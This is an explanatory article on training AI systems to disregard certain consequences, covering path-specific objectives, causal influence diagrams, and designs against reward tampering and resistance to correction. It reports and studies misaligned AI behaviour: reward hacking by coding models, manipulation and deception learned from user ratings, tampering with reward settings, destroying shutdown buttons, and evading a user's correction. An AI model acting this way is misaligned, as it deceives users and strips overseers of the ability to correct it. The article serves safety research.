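# Training AI systems to disregard some consequences of their actions, and whether the exclusion lasts

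## What does it mean for an AI system to disregard a consequence?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more common. That behaviour has effects beyond the task. A chatbot's reply can change its user's opinions, a system with access to files can edit the file that holds its score, and an action today can alter the situation months later. Some of these effects raise the score, so training can strengthen the behaviour that causes them. Some safety designs therefore ignore a chosen kind of effect, either when the developer computes the score or when the system chooses what to do. The system can still cause the effect, but gains nothing from it. This arrangement is an *exclusion*, and the part of the world it covers, such as the user's opinions, is the *excluded channel*.

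Disregarding an effect is different from being forbidden to cause it or being unaware of it. Understanding the differences requires some idea of how a score shapes the system's behaviour.

### From a score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the system that acts) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward, until the thermostat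 turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without being told what the heater does.

The usual aim is the expected sum of rewards over a whole episode,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many of the common algorithms work by comparison: an action that led to more reward than the average from that state becomes more probable, and one that led to less becomes rarer. The size of the reward enters this calculation. The way in which the action earned it does not.

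A language model's action is usually a whole reply. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people's preferences, which developers typically train a second model to predict. The *overseer* is the person, group or model whose judgement supplies the reward.

Test results and ratings only approximate what the developer wants, so a system can score well on them without doing what the developer wants. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define *reward hacking* as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They expect the problem to grow as training improves, because a better search is more likely to find the policies with the very highest reward, and those tend not to do quite what the designer intended. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and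 Leike (2020) attribute the problem to scores that measure only the end, when the designer also cares about the means.

Current models still do this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, first in the project's version history and then, in some cases, across the whole filesystem. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Exploit rates vary considerably between models, though, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

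When the score is a person's rating, an AI system can raise it by pleasing the person instead of doing the task better. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering, agreeable responses about 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed an assistant to put accuracy before agreement. Under pressure from a user, it scored 81.9% on factual questions, against 59.6% for the same model without the instruction. People nonetheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, though the quality of the emails they wrote with its help did not differ significantly. But versions instructed to flatter were rated no better than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time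 on one benchmark.

Those are ratings of finished systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used such ratings to train a small language model, with simulated users giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds it was telling users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraging drug use in users who wanted to hear that. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and treated the rest properly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how common susceptible users are, but it does suggest that a small minority is enough for a model to learn this behavior.

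### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant prepares a piece of work for a user, who rates it out of ten. Honest work gets a 6. A flattering reply deserves only a 4 for the quality of its work, but the flattery makes the user more lenient, so they give it a 9. Because the flattering reply is rated higher, training on these ratings makes flattery more common.

Now suppose the developer computes the rating as though the user had not been softened. The flattering reply scores 4, honest work still scores 6, and training favours honest work. The unsoftened user serves as the *baseline*, the default state that the developer puts in place of what the agent really did to the excluded channel. (Path-specific objectives are a general method for computing scores of this kind.)

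| Reply | Worth as work | Ordinary rating | Rating with the softening left out | Ordinary rating, less a penalty of 7 for changing the user's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Four descriptions of the softening now come apart.

A disregarded consequence may be one that is *unrewarded*. This was already true under the ordinary rating, since the developer never offered points for a softened user and the form covered only the work. Softening the user still earned 5 points, because the softened user filled in the form. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the general point that an agent can have reason to use some part of the world as a means even if its reward doesn't refer to that part.

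A consequence may be *left out of the agent's reasoning*, so that it carries no weight when the agent compares one reply with another. This is disregard in the strict sense. An assistant may understand very well how flattery works on people and still ignore that effect when choosing a reply. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack but doesn't choose it because it does not "care" about the later rewards (the scare quotes are theirs). They mean that those rewards are not part of the agent's objective. If a developer changes only the training score, the result is a little weaker. Training no longer favours flattery, but an assistant that picked up the habit elsewhere could keep it.

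A consequence may be *unknown* to the agent. Ignorance gives only limited protection. An assistant with no notion of users' moods will sometimes produce a warmer reply by chance, and if that reply earns 9, training makes it more common. The training method that Williams and colleagues used could find better-scoring behaviour only by random sampling, and it found manipulation quickly. Ignorance also ends once the agent learns more about people, whereas under the revised score flattery stays at 4 however much the agent learns.

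The consequence may instead be *penalised*. In the table, the penalty gives 6 to 2 and disregard gives 6 to 4. The ranking is the same, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Disregarding is not preventing

Penalizing attitude changes and leaving them out of the score give different results if the honest reply in the example contains a good argument that changes the user's mind about the topic without affecting the rating. The penalty of 7 applies to any change in attitude, so the honest reply's score drops from 6 to −1. A bland reply that leaves the user's attitude unchanged scores 3, which now beats both the honest reply and flattery. If the score leaves attitude changes out, the honest reply keeps its 6 and scores highest.

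Or suppose a colleague is about to walk in with good news that will soften the user's attitude, and the penalty applies no matter who causes the change. If the colleague comes in, even a perfect 10 would leave the assistant with only 3 after the penalty. It would score 6 by keeping the colleague away, so it has a reason to do that. An assistant whose score disregards the user's attitude gets the same score whether or not the colleague comes in, so it has no reason to interfere.

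Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They consider the first often preferable, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues built a toy world to illustrate this contrast. An agent is heading for a melting ice cream. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to get the 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would prevent this, but only if the designer anticipated the push and could work out what penalty to set. The alternative is to score the agent as though the person were still blocking the path, even after a push. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way without any penalty. If the person falls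 in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to whether the path is actually clear.

This score gives the agent no reason to pull the person out, either, and scores like it do not discourage accidental harm. A *side effect* is an effect on the excluded channel that the agent causes without having an incentive to cause it. An exclusion therefore protects a channel only if the channel is *robust to side effects*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it.

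### Reading incentives off a diagram

An agent has an *incentive* to do something if doing so would raise its score. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe a way to look for incentives before training the agent. They draw the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph without loops in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its scores and circles for everything else. Arrows into circles and diamonds show causal influence, while arrows into a square show what the agent can observe when it makes that decision.

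The flattery example needs four nodes. A square stands for the assistant's choice of reply, two circles stand for the quality of the work and the user's attitude, and a diamond stands for the rating. Arrows run from the square to each circle and from each circle to the diamond.

A *control incentive* on a variable is an incentive to influence that variable as a means to a higher score. The formal definition rests on a thought experiment. Take an optimal policy and its expected score, E[U]. Keep the policy's decision, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and write the resulting score as U with X_d in place of X. If

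E[U with X_d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, there is a control incentive on X. Under the ordinary rating the optimal policy is to flatter, for 9. Keep the flattering reply, but give the user the attitude they would have had after honest work, and the rating falls to 4. So the assistant has a control incentive on the user's attitude.

A quicker test needs only the diagram, not numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The path from reply to attitude to rating meets this condition. When the developer scores replies against the baseline attitude, the arrow from the user's real attitude to the score disappears. The arrow from reply to attitude remains, since flattery still softens people, but no path now runs through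 attitude to the score. The path through the quality of the work remains, so the assistant keeps its incentive to do the job well.

Their example is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and could get more of them by shifting its users' opinions. To keep those shifts from raising the reward, they reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with those preferences. If the predictions already include the influence of earlier posts, shifting opinions can raise the reward again.

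A missing path in the diagram rules out an incentive, but the presence of a path doesn't prove that there is one. This is because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws the diagram has to know the causal structure. Even when an incentive exists, an agent may not learn to act on it, either because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because the training method never exposes the agent to the benefit.

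### What designers exclude, and why

Designers have mostly applied exclusions to three channels. The flattery example involves one of them, people's judgement, which means the opinions, preferences and moods of users and overseers.

The reward mechanism is another. It includes the program that computes the reward, and the sensors and human feedback that supply it. *Tampering* is reward hacking that works by altering this mechanism. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that the program typically runs on a nearby computer, which a capable agent might find a way to alter. They cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game.

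Effects in the distant future are the last kind of consequence a system can be trained to disregard. The usual method is myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward.

A designer could instead put a value on each of these effects and add it to the score. Krueger and colleagues call this ideal but intractable in real settings. Farquhar and colleagues, in the paper on path-specific objectives, give five reasons why a designer may be unable or unwilling to do it. There may be no defensible ranking of the outcomes, as with the political views a news feed might instil. Even if there is one, people may not trust the designers to write it down. A value may be impossible to enforce, since a system that rewrites its reward program can remove the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system earned points for moving a market price.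 And a designer may prefer a division of labour, as when we ask judges to apply the law as it stands and leave the political consequences to others.

With consequences in the distant future, the difficulty is more that overseers cannot judge the system's plans. *MONA* gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Their confusion did no harm because Go has an exact score. In a task with a flawed score, an overseer may have no way to know whether an equally baffling plan is brilliant or the score is wrong.

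## How can a score leave out effects that pass through one part of the world?

In the flattery example, the developer knew how an unsoftened user would have rated each reply. In practice, only the softened user gives a rating, so the developer has to estimate the unsoftened user's rating. The agent may also need to respond to the excluded channel. For example, a recommender system needs information about its users' tastes, even if its score shouldn't reward it for changing them.

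### Taylor's formula

Jessica Taylor gave an early formula for such scores in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), crediting the original idea to Chris Olah. Let A be the system's action, B the channel to ignore, and C the outcome, which earns a score U(C). In one of Taylor's examples, C is the reward the system receives and B is the source code of the program that computes it.

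The formula involves two ways of behaving. The system's actual behaviour, d, determines the channel, and an alternative, d′, determines everything else:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where an action from d produces B, and an action from d′ together with B produces C.

The behaviour d is optimal if no alternative d′ gets a higher v_d than d itself. The system therefore looks for the best response to a channel it treats as beyond its influence, although its own behaviour sets the channel's value.

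Taylor illustrates this with a system that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The score is the number of paperclips unless someone presses the button, in which case it rewards shutting down instead.

| Action | Button afterwards | Score with the button unpressed | Score with the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
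| Make 10 paperclips, after which humans press the button | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button, which scores 9. Under Taylor's rule that isn't optimal, because with the button unpressed, making 10 paperclips would have scored more. Making 10 paperclips isn't optimal either, because the humans then press the button, and with the button pressed, shutting down would have scored 10. The only solution is to choose with equal probability between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips, which gives the button a 50% chance of ending up pressed. With that chance held fixed, each of the two actions scores 5 on average, and destroying the button scores 4.5.

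So the system has no reason to destroy the button. But in this gamble, the system makes paperclips exactly when humans press the button and shuts down when they don't, so the real score is 0 either way. Taylor also described a ten-step version of the game, for which a commenter calculated a solution with an imagined score of about 5.6 and a real score of about 1.1.

Another commenter raised a different problem. Suppose the system sees a coin flip before acting, the coin determines whether someone will press the button, and the system should make paperclips if they will and staples if they won't. Taylor's formula draws the button's state without regard to the coin, so the system always makes whichever product is worth more. For the same reason, it would ignore signs that its operators were about to shut it down.

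*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, sets the channel with a separate distribution of actions that the system doesn't optimise. Each action then has a definite score, so no gamble is needed. But the separate distribution may not match what the system does. As a commenter pointed out, if it consists of random actions that would never lead anyone to press the button, the system will treat the button as certain to be unpressed and won't check.

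The formula also has a loophole if it conditions on the button's state as evidence instead of setting that state. The system could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins. An unpressed button would then imply a win, so the formula would score the plan as if the system were certain to win.

### Path-specific objectives

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues also uses a separate baseline, but it sets the channel's value and recalculates the baseline from the current situation. If a coin flip has already decided what will happen to the button, the baseline can reflect that.

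They divide the state of the world into *delicate* state, z, and ordinary state, s. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, in the sense that actions aimed at influencing it can easily do harm. For the method to be safe, delicate state must also be robust to side effects. They give the example of a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places, but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They compare this to computer security, where making a user type out a command to delete a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

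At each decision, the designer assumes a policy for the agent's later actions and chooses a default action, ā. The designer then works out how the delicate state would develop after ā. Call the result Z_ā. The score of a candidate action a is the total reward that would follow from a if the delicate state developed in that way:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The ordinary state responds to a as usual. The delicate state still influences the ordinary state and the rewards, but with its baseline values. Strictly speaking, the objective is this score minus the score of ā. That difference is a *path-specific effect*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001 as the effect of one variable on another along chosen causal paths only. Subtracting the score of ā doesn't change the ranking of actions, because it is the same for every action the agent considers.

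The method deletes the arrows from the action to the delicate state in the causal influence diagram. It also deletes the arrows from later ordinary states to the delicate state, because otherwise the agent could affect that state indirectly. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so the agent has no control incentive on the delicate state. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues use the same test to show that their training method gives an agent no control incentive on later states.

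In the ice-cream example, the ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10, or −1 after subtracting 11 for the harm. The path-specific agent compares plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path and earns 1, with no harm to subtract.

If the person falls in by accident, the current value changes, and the agent takes the short path at its next decision. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the open path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the harm. An agent that always went the long way would do worse, since it would cause the same accidents without benefiting from them.

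The objective also does not penalize needless harm. If delay does not lower the score, an agent that pushes the person in for no reason and then walks the long way also scores 1. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues more generally that such designs often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the delicate state when computing the score. The last column of the table gives the version of each that they used in a simulated news recommender.

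| Baseline | How the designer sets the delicate state | When it is suitable | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulate a trusted policy and record what happens | The designer can simulate the whole system | Recommend articles at random |
| State | Apply a rule for how the state changes by itself | The designer knows its natural course | Each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step |
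| Fixed | Hold the state at a recorded value | The state would change little anyway | Users keep their starting interests |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the others rough substitutes. No baseline may depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly, because that would restore the excluded path. In the extreme case, where the designer uses the delicate state's real response to the agent as the baseline, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

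Several older proposals are special cases. Everitt and colleagues use a fixed baseline when they reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences. Current-reward optimisation, a method designed to counter reward tampering, also uses a fixed baseline. Decoupled approval, another such method, uses a form of policy baseline.

Choosing a baseline means judging which influences count as normal. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender may be glad of it, but a baseline fixed at their starting interests gives the system no credit for serving the new taste. A random policy also influences people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any such system makes some actions easier and others harder, and so shapes what people come to want.

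### What experiments can't measure

If the agent's action matters for only one step, two experiments are enough to compute the score. In the first, the designer takes the default action and observes the delicate state that results. In the second, the designer takes the candidate action, sets the delicate state to various values and records the reward for each. The score is the average of these rewards, weighted by how often each value occurs in the first experiment.

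This generally fails over several steps, because an intermediate event can affect the reward both directly and through the delicate state. Suppose half of a recommender's users return the day after seeing a new article, and half would return after a default article instead. Users who return see more posts, which changes their tastes. The score should count the clicks of people who return after the new article, but with the tastes they would have had after the default one.

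Suppose a returning user clicks 8 times with changed tastes and 4 times with unchanged tastes. If both articles bring back the same half of the users, everyone who returns has changed tastes, and the score averages 4 per user. If they bring back opposite halves, everyone who returns has unchanged tastes, and the average is 2. No experiment can show which case is true, because each user sees only one of the two articles first and can't also be observed on the same day after seeing the other one first.

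In a simulator, the designer can run the default action, record the delicate state, rewind, and run the candidate action with the same random numbers, substituting the recorded values for the delicate state. The resulting score is exact for the simulated users but may be wrong for real ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the baseline can be inaccurate, but point out that all three kinds still cut the path from the action to the delicate state. An error in the baseline may therefore make the agent serve people badly without giving it a reason to change them.

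For real users, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites work by Carroll and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, one can infer users' preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour over long sequences of interaction. This is difficult because one person's clicks are rarely enough to model that person's original opinions, as a commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* notes. A company would have to pool data from many users, which makes it harder to separate the opinions people already had from those the system gave them. It could learn from only one post per user, but that would throw away most of the data.

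### A simulated news recommender

The same commenter gives a small example of an exclusion in a recommender. The system lines up five posts, and at each one the user either clicks through to the next or leaves. A user clicks on a cat post with a probability of 50%. The probability for a first panda post is only 40%, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the score leaves out the new fondness for pandas, it gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click. Five panda posts then score only about 0.66, and the system shows cats.

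Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives on a larger scale, in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article, which gives the probability of a click, and a level of loyalty, which determines how often users of that type appear. A small neural network chooses what to show them. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

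Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary state, because they thought a recommender shouldn't try to change people's tastes but may win their loyalty with good service. The simulation trains a population of recommenders and, every 10 steps, replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Under the path-specific objective, the score used to choose which ones to copy is based on users' baseline interests instead of the interests they have by then.

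Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. The extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' interests still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them, because people in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, even with no incentive to change anyone's tastes, because it keeps showing each user the same favourite topics. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be among real readers, because its designers chose the rule by which interests grow.

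### When side effects do the damage

That result is relevant to the method's main assumption, that the delicate state is robust to side effects. One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm disproves the assumption, but Farquhar and colleagues see no general way to prove it, because robustness depends on circumstances and is a matter of degree. They think the assumption may be reasonable for reward programs, which designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from competing sides.

 

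Studies of social media are less reassuring. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the selection of posts shifted the emotions people expressed. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarised. Neither study isolates side effects. In the first, the experimenters altered the feed on purpose, and in the second, the feed may well have favoured whatever held people's attention. But both make it harder to assume that moods and political attitudes are robust.

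Carey defines a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, for influence of this kind. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible whenever the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects them. The redesigned recommender meets this condition, because its choice of posts affects both users' real opinions and the predicted clicks. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the articles that most interest a user, given their present views, may also be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that ignores changes of opinion would still show those articles, because the user would click on them anyway.

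Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem is more fundamental, because an agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the excluded channel. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive for this trick, the designer scores each match by what the player would have bought if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

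This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns to use a sword in both cases, and only the ranking differs. Once the original ranking is restored, the player buys the cheaper sword, so the agent gains nothing from the flashy one.

If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, a player who loses to the mace comes to overrate maces but also starts to learn how to fight with one. The score is based on an imaginary player who has gained this skill but still has the original ranking, and no such player appears in the data. Two explanations of what players buy fit everything the agent has seen. If players buy the weapon they rank highest, the imaginary player would choose the cheaper longsword, and the exclusion works. If players buy the weapon they know how to use, the imaginary player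 would choose the mace, and the agent promotes maces just as it would without the exclusion.

More data might include a few players who learned about maces without changing their ranking, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its treatment of every player on what that one artist did.

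In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, the researchers who had proposed the design agreed that a variable isn't safe merely because the agent has no control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. They had begun using the term "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish this kind of incentive from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than that, because the counterfactual score didn't seem to do what its designers intended. In the 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues relate the objection to robustness to side effects and leave the study of "incentivized side-effects" to future work.

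That answer suits the radicalising articles, where the score is correct and the harm comes along with good service. It suits the mace less well, because the score itself is wrong. The estimate attributes purchases to the player's knowledge when the inflated ranking caused them. The designer would need a better estimate or a wider exclusion. One commenter tried excluding the player's knowledge of the game as well, but observed that if the designer keeps doing this for every related variable, the agent gradually loses its ability to increase purchases. Choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

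Carey adds that the diagram test depends on what counts as the agent. A common kind of learning program estimates the total reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its goal, it has a control incentive on the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program is physically the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the world may be just as closely tuned to reward.

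### Losing useful influence

An exclusion can also remove influence that people want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, an army has a 90% chance of being strong and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An enemy sees this choice and attacks only if the army retreats. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Always defending averages 2.9 points but deceives the enemy when the army is weak. The honest policy averages 2.8. When the objective excluded the path from the army's action to the enemy's decision, the army learned the honest policy.

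In the other game, the agent sees a number and reports it to a partner, who bets on what it is. The agent usually earns its reward when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading them. All of its reward depends on influencing the partner, so when the score left out effects that pass through the partner, every report scored the same and the agent learned nothing. An alternative called shielding, which checks each new policy and rejects it if it is deceptive, found the best honest policy in both games. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which would be hard outside such small games.

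Another option is to limit the amount of influence, but this doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to build it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can build up influence over the person it advises, up to a level that depends on its patience, meaning how much it values future rounds. With a patience of 0.6, it stops at an influence of one third. With 0.9 it stops at eight ninths, and with 0.99 at about 0.99, which is close to the influence of a system acting directly. If the influence of each message is capped, the adviser still has an incentive to build influence as long as it is below the cap.

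Carey recommends choosing between exclusions and penalties according to what the designer is worried about. A path-specific objective is suitable if the worry is that a recommender will manipulate its users on purpose. A penalty for departures from the baseline is better if the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to protect it from anyone's influence. A recommender with such a penalty might suppress content from political groups trying to radicalise its users.

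Kanwal and Tran would rather regulate influence on people's preferences than exclude it. They sketch a system that maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, with limits on how far it may put the person's immediate wants in conflict with their longer-term values and on how much the person would later regret the outcome. The proposal is untested, and it requires designers to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. Path-specific objectives do not require designers to rank those changes, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which parts of the world to treat as delicate is also a complicated ethical decision.

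## How can an agent be kept from caring about its own reward mechanism?

Developers' first attempt at a reward function is often wrong, so an agent should not tamper with its reward mechanism but should let people correct it. Some designs prevent the tampering but don't stop the agent from resisting corrections.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

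D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area).

The settings D and R are each +1 or −1. Each has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile flips the setting. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user stands on another tile and corrects both settings if the agent passes.

| In the goal area | Initial reward (D = −1, R = +1) | After the user's correction (D = +1, R = −1) | After tampering (D = +1, R = +1) |
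|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, whatever function produces it. The last column is never lower than the other two, so the agent's best plan is to set both D and R to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

In a more complex world, the agent would also have reason to protect its tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent maximising all its future reward would want to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. Even the prospect of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people in the meantime.

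### Judging the future by the current reward

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. In *current-reward optimisation*, the agent predicts how each plan would turn out and scores the result with the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, while a current-reward agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The current-reward agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting, because it still counts each diamond as −1 when it compares plans.

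This makes the agent's behaviour inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call agents that plan for such changes *TI-considering* and agents that don't *TI-ignoring* (TI stands for time-inconsistency).

A TI-considering agent foresees that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in force at the time. At the start, it wants rocks. If it meets the user, it will be corrected and go on to collect diamonds, which it currently counts as a loss. It therefore avoids correction by walking around the user, and collects rocks without tampering with the settings.

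Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems tend to preserve their goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to benevolent goals. An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to harm people, but it could still gain by making them less likely to override it. Clark's argument applies to agents that treat their objective as settled and expect no useful correction from people, not to agents that are uncertain about their objective and expect oversight to help.

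A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it will keep its current reward function and control all its later actions. Under that assumption, meeting the user changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to take a detour. It sets off to collect rocks, passes the user, and collects diamonds from then on. This indifference to correction resembles utility indifference, a proposal to add compensating terms to an agent's utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is) so that the agent neither gains nor loses by being corrected.

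But a TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the function or to let the user change it. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if no one intends it. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will next take the action that looks best, and it may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally produce TI-considering ones.

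### The reward function the agent would have had

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't anticipate corrections, so it works toward the wrong goal until it meets the user. A *counterfactual reward* agent can avoid this by using the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a safe policy chosen by the designer.

In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The agent gains nothing by flipping the settings itself, because its real behaviour can't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

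The agent does have an incentive to find out what that reward function would have been. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the user sees the agent scratching the diamonds and changes the reward to discourage this. The agent disregards the change because, under the safe policy, it would never have touched a diamond and the user would have had no reason to change the reward.

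Another option is for the agent to treat corrections as evidence of what the user wants. The designer then has to supply a model of how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual model, in which the user acts more or less rationally, doesn't describe corrections that the agent has tampered with. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

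One proposal is to combine the approaches. The agent would anticipate corrections to its reward function but ignore the possibility that the user will change the process by which it learns from those corrections. If that process caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that always outputs the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### What has to be true of the reward function

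These results depend on three assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The reward function must also carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption if it also plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

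Finally, the reward must depend on the state of the task and not on the reward function. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for every time step on which the diamond setting is +1, hoping that the agent will seek out the user. The agent can get the same bonus by stepping on the tile. Even an agent that judges everything by its current reward function will do this, because that function now rewards changing the setting.

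An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In another version of the grid, the reward function's only input is the view from the agent's camera, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current function rewards the pictures too.

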